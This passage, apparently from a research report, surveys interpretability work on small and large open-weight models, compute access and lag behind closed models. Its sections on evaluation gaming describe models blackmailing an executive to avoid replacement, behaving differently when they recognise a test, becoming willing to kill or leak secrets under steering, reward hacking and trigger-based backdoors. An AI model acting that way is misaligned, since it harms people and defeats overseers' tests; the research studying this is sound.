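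The strength of a steering vector may also need adjusting. In an informal experiment, *Steering Might Stop Working Soon* found that larger models had a narrower range of strengths that changed an answer without damaging the output. If this holds generally, a researcher who copies the strength used on a small model could wrongly conclude that steering fails on the large one.

### Evaluation gaming in GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5

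Some behaviour may not appear in a small model. The UK AI Security Institute's Model Transparency Team encountered this problem in early 2026 while studying whether models behave better when they recognise a test. Recognising the test is called evaluation awareness, and changing behaviour as a result is called evaluation gaming, which could make a dangerous model look safe.

Read and colleagues used honeypots, invented situations that give a model a tempting opportunity to misbehave. One was the blackmail scenario from Anthropic's Agentic Misalignment tests, in which a model working as a company's email assistant learns that an executive plans to replace it. The model also finds messages showing that the executive is having an affair, which it could threaten to reveal.

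The team reported signs of evaluation gaming in the 744-billion-parameter GLM-5 about a month after the model's release. It also found evaluation awareness in the one-trillion-parameter Kimi K2.5, but not in smaller models.

The results for Kimi K2.5 show why awareness and gaming need separate tests. Its reasoning mentioned that the situation might be a test in about 25% of the blackmail runs. It attempted blackmail about as often in those runs as in the others, so the difference

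P(blackmail | mentions a test) − P(blackmail | doesn't mention a test)

was close to zero. In another scenario, built around an email about funding, other researchers saw such remarks in only about 7% of runs. The frequency therefore depends on the scenario as well as on the model.

This comparison uses only text, so it can miss cases where a model recognises a test without saying so. A difference between the two groups of runs would also not prove that awareness changed the behaviour, because whatever prompted the model to mention the test might have affected its behaviour too. To test whether awareness was the cause, the researchers needed to change the model's internal state.

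The evidence doesn't show that evaluation gaming appears only above a certain size, because large and small models also differ in their training data, their reinforcement learning and how much they reason before they answer. The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* reported scores from Neo Research, a Singapore evaluation company that used a version of Anthropic's test in 2026. Kimi K2.6 scored 60% for recognising the test and adjusting its responses, GLM-5.1 scored 39%, and DeepSeek V4-Pro, the largest of the three, scored lowest at 17%.

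Smaller models may also represent the distinction between tests and ordinary use without acting on it. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* trained linear probes on Llama 3.3 70B that could separate real evaluation prompts from prompts in ordinary use. The probes also classified existing safety tests as tests, which suggests that the model represents them as artificial. A group with two H100s can therefore study how a model represents being tested. To find out how this representation leads GLM-5 to change its behaviour, the group has to study GLM-5 or another model that also behaves differently when tested.

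Researchers can also train a small model to show the missing behaviour, as in the experiment with Python type hints. They then know what the model learned and can check whether their method detects it. But behaviour deliberately trained into a small model may work differently internally from behaviour a large model picked up on its own.

### Steering GLM-5 with unrelated vectors

In its next study, the institute tried to suppress GLM-5's evaluation awareness by copying a method Anthropic had used on its own models. The available details come from Smith's *UK AISI Team Finds Control Steering Vectors Skew GLM-5 Alignment Tests*, an AI-generated news summary, so they are less reliable than the team's own description would be.

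The team computed a steering vector for each layer from pairs of contrasting texts, such as one describing an evaluation and one describing real use. It then added the vectors at all layers at once during the blackmail scenario. If the vectors suppress the model's recognition of the test, it should behave more as it would in real use. The team also gave the steered model mathematics and function-calling tests to check that steering hadn't simply damaged it.

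For comparison, the team computed control vectors from sentence pairs unrelated to testing, such as "She placed the book on the bottom shelf" and "She placed the book on the top shelf". If evaluation awareness affects blackmail, the intended vectors should change the blackmail rate much more than the book vector does.

Steering GLM-5 with the book vector changed its blackmail rate about as much as one of the intended vectors did. The model usually blackmailed when steered towards "bottom shelf", but when steered towards "top shelf" it never did and often stated that it was in an evaluation. The effects didn't grow steadily with steering strength. One vector could reduce both the model's remarks about testing and its misbehaviour in runs without such remarks.

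Anthropic had reported a different result for its own model. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* quotes an Anthropic system card in which random controls had "substantially smaller effects" than the main steering vector. The results may differ because of the two companies' models or because of the controls. A vector made from two real sentences points in a direction that the model uses to process text, while a random vector mostly doesn't. Adding a vector at every layer could also make the problem worse, because each addition stays in the residual stream and later ones build on it.

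A book vector can affect blackmail without having any meaning related to blackmail. If a small change v at one layer alters the output by approximately Jv, where J is the matrix of gradients, then adding any direction n with Jn = 0 leaves the output the same, so very different vectors can have identical effects. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that researchers can't recover a unique steering vector from a model's behaviour for this kind of reason. In their experiments, perpendicular changes to a vector hardly affected how well it steered several models.

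Part of the problem would have been visible on a much smaller model. *Steering towards “automated grading” degrades alignment* describes a steering experiment on Qwen3.6-27B, which fits on one H100 at 16 bits. The researchers wrote 270 pairs of prompts, with one prompt in each pair telling the model that a script would verify its answer and the other that a human would evaluate it. They then steered the model by adding the average difference in activations between the paired prompts at a single layer. Steering towards the script prompts made the model more willing to kill or leak secrets in Agentic Misalignment scenarios.

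A reader repeated some of the tests and added a random vector of the same length as the original. The table gives results at strengths of −0.3 and +0.3, where the original vector's positive direction is towards automated grading.

| Test | Original vector, −0.3 / +0.3 | Random vector, −0.3 / +0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Killing scenario | 14% / 84% | 54% / 36% |
| Leaking scenario | 34% / 92% | 94% / 48% |
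| Reward-hacking score | 5 / 32 | 17 / 14 |
| TruthfulQA accuracy | 88% / 80% | 85% / 86% |

The random vector changed the leaking rate by 46 percentage points, while the original vector changed it by 58 in the opposite direction. The random vector had almost no effect on reward hacking (gaming a scoring rule) or on TruthfulQA, a test of common false beliefs. The Agentic Misalignment scenarios therefore seem unusually sensitive to any disturbance, while the original vector had a more specific effect on the other two tests. All the percentages for the two scenarios are multiples of 2, which suggests about 50 runs each. With that many runs, a 46-point gap is very unlikely to be chance. But one random vector can't show how much the effects of random vectors vary, so a careful experiment would need many.

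According to Smith, the institute still considers it likely that Anthropic's experiments revealed real evaluation gaming, but recommends caution about safety claims based on steering. The institute also tried vectors meant to change what GLM-5 believes a test is for, such as safety or ability. In preliminary results, these seemed at least as effective as suppressing evaluation awareness. The Qwen experiment is another reason for caution about steering-based safety claims, and it did not require a multi-GPU machine.

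### What small models do well

Small models are much cheaper to study. One H100 costs about $4 an hour, compared with around $50 for a node of eight H200s. A complete patching map of a 100-token prompt takes 3,200 runs on R1-Distill-Llama-8B, compared with 6,100 on the full R1. Each run also needs less arithmetic, so the whole map takes about a ninth as much. These savings let a researcher repeat an experiment with different prompts, seeds and controls instead of relying on one expensive result.

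Small models also allow more complete analyses. *Llama Scope* (2024) provides 256 SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B, covering every layer and several places within each, so researchers can follow a feature from the layer where it first appears to the later layers that use it. Goodfire's two public SAEs for R1 appear to cover a single layer, which isn't enough to trace features this way.

Researchers also use smaller models to try to replicate findings from models whose weights are not public. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 has directions for emotions that affect its behaviour, but published neither the model's weights nor its code for the study. *Reproducing Emotion Vector Part I* describes an attempt to find similar directions in Llama 3.1 8B. Such work tests whether a phenomenon is general, but it can't check Anthropic's measurements of Claude.

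Golechha, Black and Bloom at the institute carried out a larger replication of this kind, using open models, training environments and software. They repeated an Anthropic experiment in which models that learned to cheat on coding tasks during reinforcement learning also misbehaved in unrelated situations. Their models consistently learned to cheat, but only some evaluations then showed severe misbehaviour. The link between cheating and wider misbehaviour may therefore depend on the model or the training details, and outsiders couldn't have learned that from Anthropic's results alone.

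A failed replication on a small model is harder to interpret. *Interim research report mechanisms of awareness* used Gemma 3 to repeat earlier experiments that trained a model to take risks. Changing a single layer or adding one steering vector was enough to reproduce a backdoor, which makes the model take risks only when a trigger appears in the prompt. But the model didn't show the awareness of its backdoor that the original study had reported. The researchers suspected that either the original result was due to chance or Gemma 3 was too small. A test on a larger model would be needed to tell which.

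### Checking a result on the large model

The table shows what a result from a stand-in can establish and how a group could test it on a model of R1's size. The times assume the model is already loaded and runs at Goodfire's speed, except for patching, where they assume one run per second.

| Result on the small model | What it establishes | Test on the large model |
|---|---|---|
| A probe detects a property | The small model represents it | Train a new probe on 10,000 texts (under three minutes of processing) |
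| A steering vector changes behaviour | The direction affects the small model | Recompute the vector, try several strengths, and compare it with many control vectors |
| Patching identifies important locations | The small model uses information there | Rank locations by gradient and patch the top 50 (about a minute of patching) |
| An SAE feature tracks a behaviour | The behaviour has a readable signal in the small model | Look for it in a published SAE, or train one for a single layer (about $8,000, excluding storage) |
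| A method gives misleading results | The method can fail | Repeat the control that exposed the failure |
| A behaviour doesn't appear | That model didn't show it in that test | Test the large model's text output |

Most of these tests are much cheaper than making the original discovery on the large model. One day on an eight-H200 node is enough to load R1, train a probe, try some steering vectors and patch a short list of locations, and it costs $1,100 to $1,300 at AWS's reservation rates.

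A group can test the large model's text output first, since this needs only an ordinary API. *From 8B to Frontier* extended a study of blackmail by an 8-billion-parameter model to much larger models in this way, without looking at their internals. If the large model behaves differently from the stand-in, the group learns this before it spends months explaining the small model's behaviour. If they behave alike, the group still has to check whether the same internal process is responsible. The researchers who steered Qwen3.6-27B plan to repeat their work on larger open-weight models such as Kimi K3.

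## How far outside research sits below the open-weight frontier

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues, who built NDIF, made what appears to be the only broad measurement of which models interpretability researchers study. They recorded the largest model in each of 184 papers on the internals of open-weight models. Of the papers since February 2023, 60.6% were on models that score below 40% on MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge.

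MMLU has about 16,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from school mathematics to professional law. Each question has four possible answers, so random guessing scores about 25%. Llama 3.1 405B, the leading open-weight model at the time of the survey, scores nearly 90%.

### The survey of 184 papers

The team started from the 411 works cited in a 2024 review of interpretability research. It removed papers from before 2019, papers without experiments, and papers that studied only closed, custom or non-transformer models. It then looked up each remaining paper's largest model on two public leaderboards and averaged the scores if both listed it. Some models had no score, mostly BERT and its relatives, which are older, small models that fill in missing words. The team gave these the score of a model with a similar number of parameters.

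The models in the papers also fell further behind in size. In 2019 and 2020, the median open-weight model released was 2.7 times as large as the median model in the papers. By 2024, it was 10.3 times as large. These ratios compare medians, so the gap to the largest open-weight models was greater.

The survey has several weaknesses. It draws its papers from one review's citations, which favour well-known work and the topics the reviewers cared about. The data end in 2024, before DeepSeek-R1 and the trillion-parameter models that followed. Experiments also take months to write up, so a paper from spring 2023 could hardly have used a model released that February. The researchers also had a stake in the result, because they were proposing NDIF as a remedy. However, the survey records only the largest model in each paper, which overstates the model size used in a typical experiment.

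MMLU is now too easy to separate the best models, and the 40% threshold is a poor test of whether GPU memory held researchers back. Meta reported a score of about 45% for Llama 2 7B in July 2023, and Mistral reported about 60% for its own 7-billion-parameter model two months later. Either model needs less than 15 GB of memory at 16 bits and runs on a good gaming GPU, so most researchers who started a project later could have chosen a model above 40% without buying hardware. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues suggest that engineering and infrastructure barriers may explain part of the gap. Those barriers would explain the growing difference in model size better than they would explain the 60.6% figure.

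### Which models recent papers use

Nobody seems to have repeated the count for 2025 or 2026. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that an "interpretability gap" may widen as models grow, but they mean the gap between what models can do and what researchers understand about them.

*The Grammar of Transformers* (2026) is the closest thing to a newer count, but it covers only research on grammar. It reviewed papers up to July 2025 and found that 30% of the results in its database came from BERT, and 58% from BERT and its variants together. The review attributes this mainly to BERT's early release, good performance and suitability for many questions. Grammar is a special case because even BERT, with a few hundred million parameters at most, handles it well. Studying deception or long chains of reasoning requires a more capable model.

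Recent papers on other topics use larger models, but many of those models are still small. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for comparing interpretability methods, used Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 2B, Qwen2.5 0.5B and GPT-2 Small, which has 117 million parameters and dates from 2019. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of how models count letters, used models of up to 9 billion parameters on one 48 GB GPU. *Pando* (2026) tested interpretability methods on 720 fine-tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B. Both 2026 papers appeared in April, when the Gemma 2 models were nearly two years old.

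The models studied are further behind the frontier in capability than in age. *Pando* studied Gemma 2 2B, which Google reports scores about 51% on MMLU. The largest model in Meta's original LLaMA family scored 63% in February 2023, so by this measure *Pando* used a model less capable than the best open-weight model of three years earlier. The letter-counting study used Gemma 2 9B, which scores about 71%. Open-weight models first reached that score around the end of 2023, so the study was a little over two years behind.

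These examples aren't a random sample. Some outside researchers work with larger models, such as the 70- and 72-billion-parameter models in the quantization and evaluation-awareness studies described earlier. But the examples show that papers on models of 2 to 9 billion parameters were still common after trillion-parameter weights became available.

### What computing power universities have

Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues surveyed 50 academic AI researchers at 35 institutions in April 2024 for *$100K or 100 Days* (2024). The typical respondent could use four GPUs for several days at a time, and the better-equipped could use 8 to 16. Only 10% had access to H100s, then the newest GPUs, and 85% had no budget for cloud computing.

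How large a model four GPUs can hold depends on their type. Together, four RTX 3090 gaming cards have 96 GB of memory, four A6000 workstation cards have 192 GB, and four A100s have 320 GB. Llama 3.1 70B, at 140 GB, fits on the A6000s or the A100s. DeepSeek-R1 doesn't fit on any of these sets, even at 4 bits.

In the survey, 41% of respondents said their institution's cluster didn't support jobs on several nodes. One called the lack of connections between nodes "a bummer for fitting any greater than 7B-parameter models". Others complained of waiting two or three days for GPUs, and longer before conference deadlines.

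The survey was small, and Khandelwal and colleagues recruited people through Twitter, academic Slack channels and word of mouth. About 60% of the respondents were PhD students. The survey covered AI research in general, though 57% of respondents said they used GPUs to analyse models. The figures are old, but *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (November 2026) still relied on a 2024 survey with the same results, which suggests nobody has published a better survey.

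*Envisioning National Resources for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024), a report on an NSF workshop, describes a similar arrangement in which researchers developed methods on about one 48 GB GPU each, then moved to a handful of shared machines with eight A100s each for larger experiments. Such a machine has up to 640 GB of memory, as much as an eight-H100 node, so a few university groups could probably load a very large model at 4 bits. But a group would need the whole machine to itself, which is difficult when dozens of people share it.

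Universities tend to buy hardware because it costs less over time. Khandelwal and colleagues put the purchase price of a machine with eight 80 GB A100s at under $200,000, compared with about $650,000 to reserve one from AWS for five years. If the purchased machine runs continuously for those five years, it costs less than $5 an hour before electricity and staff, compared with about $15 for the reservation. But a university that bought A100s in 2024 can't exchange them for B300s when a 2.8-trillion-parameter model appears, whereas a cloud customer can switch if B300s are available.

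### Public computing programmes

The main American programme is the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), which gives researchers access to computing, data and models from federal agencies and companies. NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* reports that the programme has supported more than 600 research teams and 6,000 students since 2024. The teams work on subjects ranging from crop pests to cancer treatment, and NSF doesn't give the number of GPU-hours they received, so an interpretability group can't tell from these figures whether it could get a full node for a month.

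NAIRR supports interpretability research through NDIF, which uses NAIRR resources and the DeltaAI cluster. This may help more researchers than granting each group its own GPU time, because NDIF also provides the software.

Access to American national computing resources is uneven. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* found that researchers at universities in the top category for research activity made up about 71% of users between 2014 and 2023 and used roughly three-quarters of the computing time. A respondent to the 2024 survey, who taught at a liberal arts college, had no cluster, only a desktop computer with four RTX 3090s.

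Other countries have large public machines too. Britain's Isambard-AI has 5,448 GPUs, so a job using 16 GPUs, enough to probe Kimi K2.5, would take up 0.3% of it. JUPITER, the largest European public supercomputer, has about 24,000 GPUs. A respondent to Khandelwal and colleagues' survey expected Swiss universities to share 10,000 H100s. In December 2024, Canada announced a national AI computing strategy worth up to C$2 billion, but some of that money is for businesses.

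For a small group, access rules matter more than a cluster's total size. *An Empirical Analysis of High-Performance Computing Education in Germany* (2026) found 87 academic clusters, 14 of them among the world's 500 fastest supercomputers. Ten of the 87 were open only to particular research groups. Outside researchers needed a peer-reviewed proposal to use twelve others and a simple request to use nine. *Institutional Research Computing Capabilities in Australia* (2025) reports that four institutions held about 74% of the GPU capacity owned by Australian research institutions in 2024.

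Peer-reviewed proposals are poorly suited to exploratory interpretability work, and the model a team proposes to study may be out of date by the time the committee decides. Between late July and 1 December 2026, developers released the weights of six of the large models listed at the start.

### Who has studied the largest models

Most of the groups that have studied the internals of models with about 700 billion parameters or more work outside ordinary university laboratories. Goodfire is a company, the UK AI Security Institute is a government body, and NDIF, though based at a university, depends on a national grant and a supercomputing centre. Herbst and colleagues at the University of Hamburg had to stop at 30 billion parameters.

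Nonprofits also fund computing for independent researchers. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), a paper on probing, acknowledges a computing grant from the Center for AI Safety, a fellowship from the training programme MATS and a small grant from BlueDot Impact. Such grants can be faster to get than a national allocation, but no public totals show how much GPU time they provide.

The table shows the largest open-weight model reported for each type of analysis in the work discussed here. Other groups may have gone further without publishing. The table counts months from each model's release to November 2026, when Moonshot AI released Kimi K3.1 Pro. Where possible, it also gives the model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, publishes the index. The row on SAEs for every layer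 comes from *Qwen-Scope* (2026), which covers seven Qwen models.

| Analysis | Largest model | Group | Hardware | Model released | Months behind | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probes | Kimi K2.5 (1T) | UK AI Security Institute | 16 H100s | January 2026 | 10 | 148.2 |
| Steering vectors | GLM-5 (744B) | UK AI Security Institute | — | February 2026 | 9 | 146.6 |
| Logit lens | Kimi K2 (1T, 4-bit copy) | Brauer and colleagues | Three or four H200s | July 2025 | 16 | — |
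| Gradients | DeepSeek-V3 (671B, 4-bit copy) | Brauer and colleagues | Three or four H200s | December 2024 | 23 | — |
| SAE for one layer, unreleased | Kimi K2 Thinking (1T) | Goodfire | 80 GPUs | November 2025 | 12 | 145.6 |
| SAE for one layer, public | DeepSeek-R1 (671B) | Goodfire | — | January 2025 | 22 | — |
| SAEs for every layer | Qwen3-30B-A3B (30B) | *Qwen-Scope* | — | April 2025 | 19 | — |
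| Cross-layer transcoders | Gemma 3 1B | Google DeepMind | — | March 2025 | 20 | — |

The months overstate how far behind the research was when it was done. The institute had results on GLM-5 within about a month of its release and on Kimi K2.5 within three, and Goodfire had SAEs for R1 about as quickly. A well-equipped group can therefore start light analysis almost as soon as the weights are public. The models in the table now trail the frontier because developers have since released better ones, and few internal analyses of those have been published.

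For heavier analyses, measuring the gap in months misses the difference in model size. Qwen3-30B-A3B is three months older than Kimi K2 but has a thirtieth as many parameters. *Qwen-Scope* also covers the newer Qwen3.5-27B, so a researcher can now study every layer of a 2026 model with ready-made SAEs. Complete sets of cross-layer transcoders are limited to models with up to one billion parameters.

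ECI scores are approximate. Epoch AI's interval for Kimi K2.5 is 145.1 to 154.6 and its interval for GLM-5 is 143.9 to 153.0, so it is unclear which model ranks higher. The highest-scoring open-weight model in the same data is Kimi K2.6, at 151.6. The data predate Kimi K3, and later models have probably moved the frontier well beyond that score.

### What different groups could reach

The next table estimates the largest model that a given group could study, rather than the largest that someone has studied. The estimates use the memory figures given earlier, with a tenth of GPU memory set aside for overhead. The table compares months in the same way.

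| Access | Recent model within reach | Released | Months behind | Practical analyses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One 80 GB GPU | Gemma 4 31B at 16 bits (62 GB) | April 2026 | 7 | Probes, steering, patching; an SAE for a few layers |
| Four 80 GB GPUs | Qwen3.5 397B at 4 bits (about 200 GB) | February 2026 | 9 | Probes, steering, patching; gradients with suitable software |
| Eight H200s | Ergo at 4 bits (626 GB) | December 2026 | 0 | Probes and steering; an SAE for one layer with enough money |
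| Eight B300s | Kimi K3.1 Pro (at least 1,400 GB) | November 2026 | 0 | Probes and steering |
| NDIF only | DeepSeek-R1 (671 GB) | January 2025 | 22 | Probes, steering, short patching jobs |

All these entries assume the software supports the model, which is least certain for the newest models, such as Kimi K3.1 Pro. The NDIF row also assumes that NDIF's model list hasn't changed since June.

NDIF has the oldest model in the table, but size is no longer a reliable guide to capability. Epoch AI gives a score of 144.9 to Qwen 3.5 Flash, a hosted version of a model with 35 billion parameters. The May 2025 update of DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion, scores 142.2. The intervals overlap, and the hosted version may differ from the downloadable weights. Even so, a researcher with one good GPU can probably study a model about as capable as the largest one on NDIF. The full R1 is still better for studying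 a very large network, reproducing Goodfire's results or testing whether size itself matters.

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises an August 2025 analysis which found that models small enough for a consumer GPU matched the best models from a year or less before. The real delay may be longer, because developers sometimes tune small models to do well on benchmarks. Even so, a group with a single GPU can study a model less than three years behind the best.

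### Why researchers still choose small models

The typical respondent to the 2024 survey had about four A100s, which is enough memory to study 70-billion-parameter models routinely, yet the largest model in the *MIB* benchmark has eight billion parameters. Lack of memory is thus a weak explanation for the gap between 8 and 70 billion parameters, but a much stronger one for the gap between 70 billion and a trillion, where a group needs a full modern node or several older ones.

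Existing tools explain part of the preference for small models. *Pando* reports choosing Gemma 2 2B because it allowed fast iteration and worked with Gemma Scope's SAEs and an existing circuit-tracing program. Starting with those tools can save months. But tools for large models are scarce partly because the compute needed to make them is so expensive, so compute costs also affect the choice of model indirectly. *Qwen-Scope* offers a way to test how much existing tools matter. If available SAEs strongly influence the choice of model, papers on Qwen3.5-27B should become more common over the next year or two.

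Some experiments also need many models. *Pando* trained 20 models for each combination of settings, with 100,000 examples per model, to check that its results didn't depend on a single training run. A model like DeepSeek-R1 would require about 14 times as much arithmetic per token as Gemma 2 2B, because it has 37 billion active parameters compared with 2.6 billion. Each run would also occupy at least one node. Even a company with plenty of GPUs would probably start this kind of study on a small model.

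Large MoE models also make it hard to study the effects of model size. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) compared models from 0.27 to 70 billion parameters, using families that come in several sizes, such as Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5. It notes that MoE designs make it difficult to establish consistent trends across families. Nobody publishes a trillion-parameter model together with otherwise identical versions at a tenth and a hundredth of its size.

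Researchers may also use small models out of habit, but this is hard to separate from good scientific reasons. *MIB* includes GPT-2 Small because researchers have studied it thoroughly, while acknowledging that the model may work in qualitatively different ways from larger ones. A new method is easier to check on a familiar model because researchers already know what some of the model's parts do. But methods refined on GPT-2 may then fail on the models people use.

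*Architecture, Not Scale* (2026) casts doubt on another possible reason for choosing small models, the belief that large ones are harder to interpret. It reports a search for three kinds of circuit in six models, in which attention design predicted the result better than size did. In models whose attention heads share keys and values, as Llama 3.1 405B's do, a circuit was usually concentrated in one or two heads. In models where every head has its own keys and values, circuits were more spread out and changed with the input. Six models are too few to settle the question, and DeepSeek's large models use a third attention design.

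Studying small models would be less of a limitation if large models used the same mechanisms. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) describes some evidence that they do. In the Pythia models, a family built for research, several circuits develop in a similar order during training regardless of model size. The paper also notes that researchers usually want to make general claims about language models but find it hard to define which models a claim covers, or to explain why they chose the ones they studied.

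Reviewers could push for larger models by asking authors to justify the size they chose. Many papers stop below ten billion parameters, which suggests that reviewers seldom do this, but there is no survey of what reviewers ask for. A reviewer may also reasonably think it unfair to demand an experiment that most groups can't afford.

The low price of light analysis is the strongest evidence that computing power isn't the decisive limit. The UK institute's lie-detection runs on Kimi K2.5 used only about $7 of GPU time. But reserving the same number of GPUs from AWS costs at least $2,300, and most respondents to Khandelwal and colleagues' survey had no cloud budget at all. A group also has to get the experiment working first, which takes far longer than the final run.

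Computing power thus limits different researchers in different ways. Someone studying grammar in BERT probably isn't held back by a lack of H200s. A PhD student who wants to know how GLM-5 recognises a test may need only a few thousand dollars and help with the software. A group that wants SAEs for every layer of a trillion-parameter model cannot afford them, and changing its research habits will not help.

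### The distance to the best closed models

The most capable open-weight models are themselves behind the best closed ones. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated the average lag at three months, or about seven points on its Epoch Capabilities Index. In May 2026, it estimated the average lag since January at four months, or eight points.

Kimi K2.6, for example, scored 151.6 on the index when it was released in April 2026. Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro had already scored 153.5 in November 2025, so Kimi K2.6 was at least five months behind. It was also nearly eight points behind OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, which came out within days of it and scored 159.4.

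Other estimates fall in a similar range. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the gap at five ECI points on 1 September 2026 and calculates a lag of about 4.4 months from METR's data on the length of tasks models can complete. NDTV's *China Launches World's Largest Open AI Model To Rival US Tech Giants* reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis found Kimi K3 comparable to GPT-5.5, which was about three months older. The gap narrows when a strong open-weight model appears and widens again with the next closed release.

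The lag is longer for some abilities. In October 2026, Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on its index of cyber capabilities, matched closed models from six to seven months earlier. Open-weight models were about seven months behind on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly.

Researchers who probe Kimi K2.5 are further behind the best systems overall than behind the best open-weight models. The model was ten months old in November 2026, and adding the four-month lag between open and closed models puts it 14 months behind the best systems. ECI scores give a similar gap of 15 months, since GPT-5 passed Kimi K2.5's score in August 2025.

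| Model studied | Closed model with a similar or higher ECI score | Closed model released | Months before November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 (148.2) | GPT-5 (150.0) | August 2025 | 15 |
| DeepSeek-R1, May 2025 version (142.2) | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (142.0) | February 2025 | 21 |

The distance is more than three years for a paper on Gemma 2 2B. All these figures could be off by several months, because the length of time that one index point represents depends on when developers released their models. More GPUs would help outside researchers catch up with the open-weight frontier, but not with closed models, whose weights they can't download.
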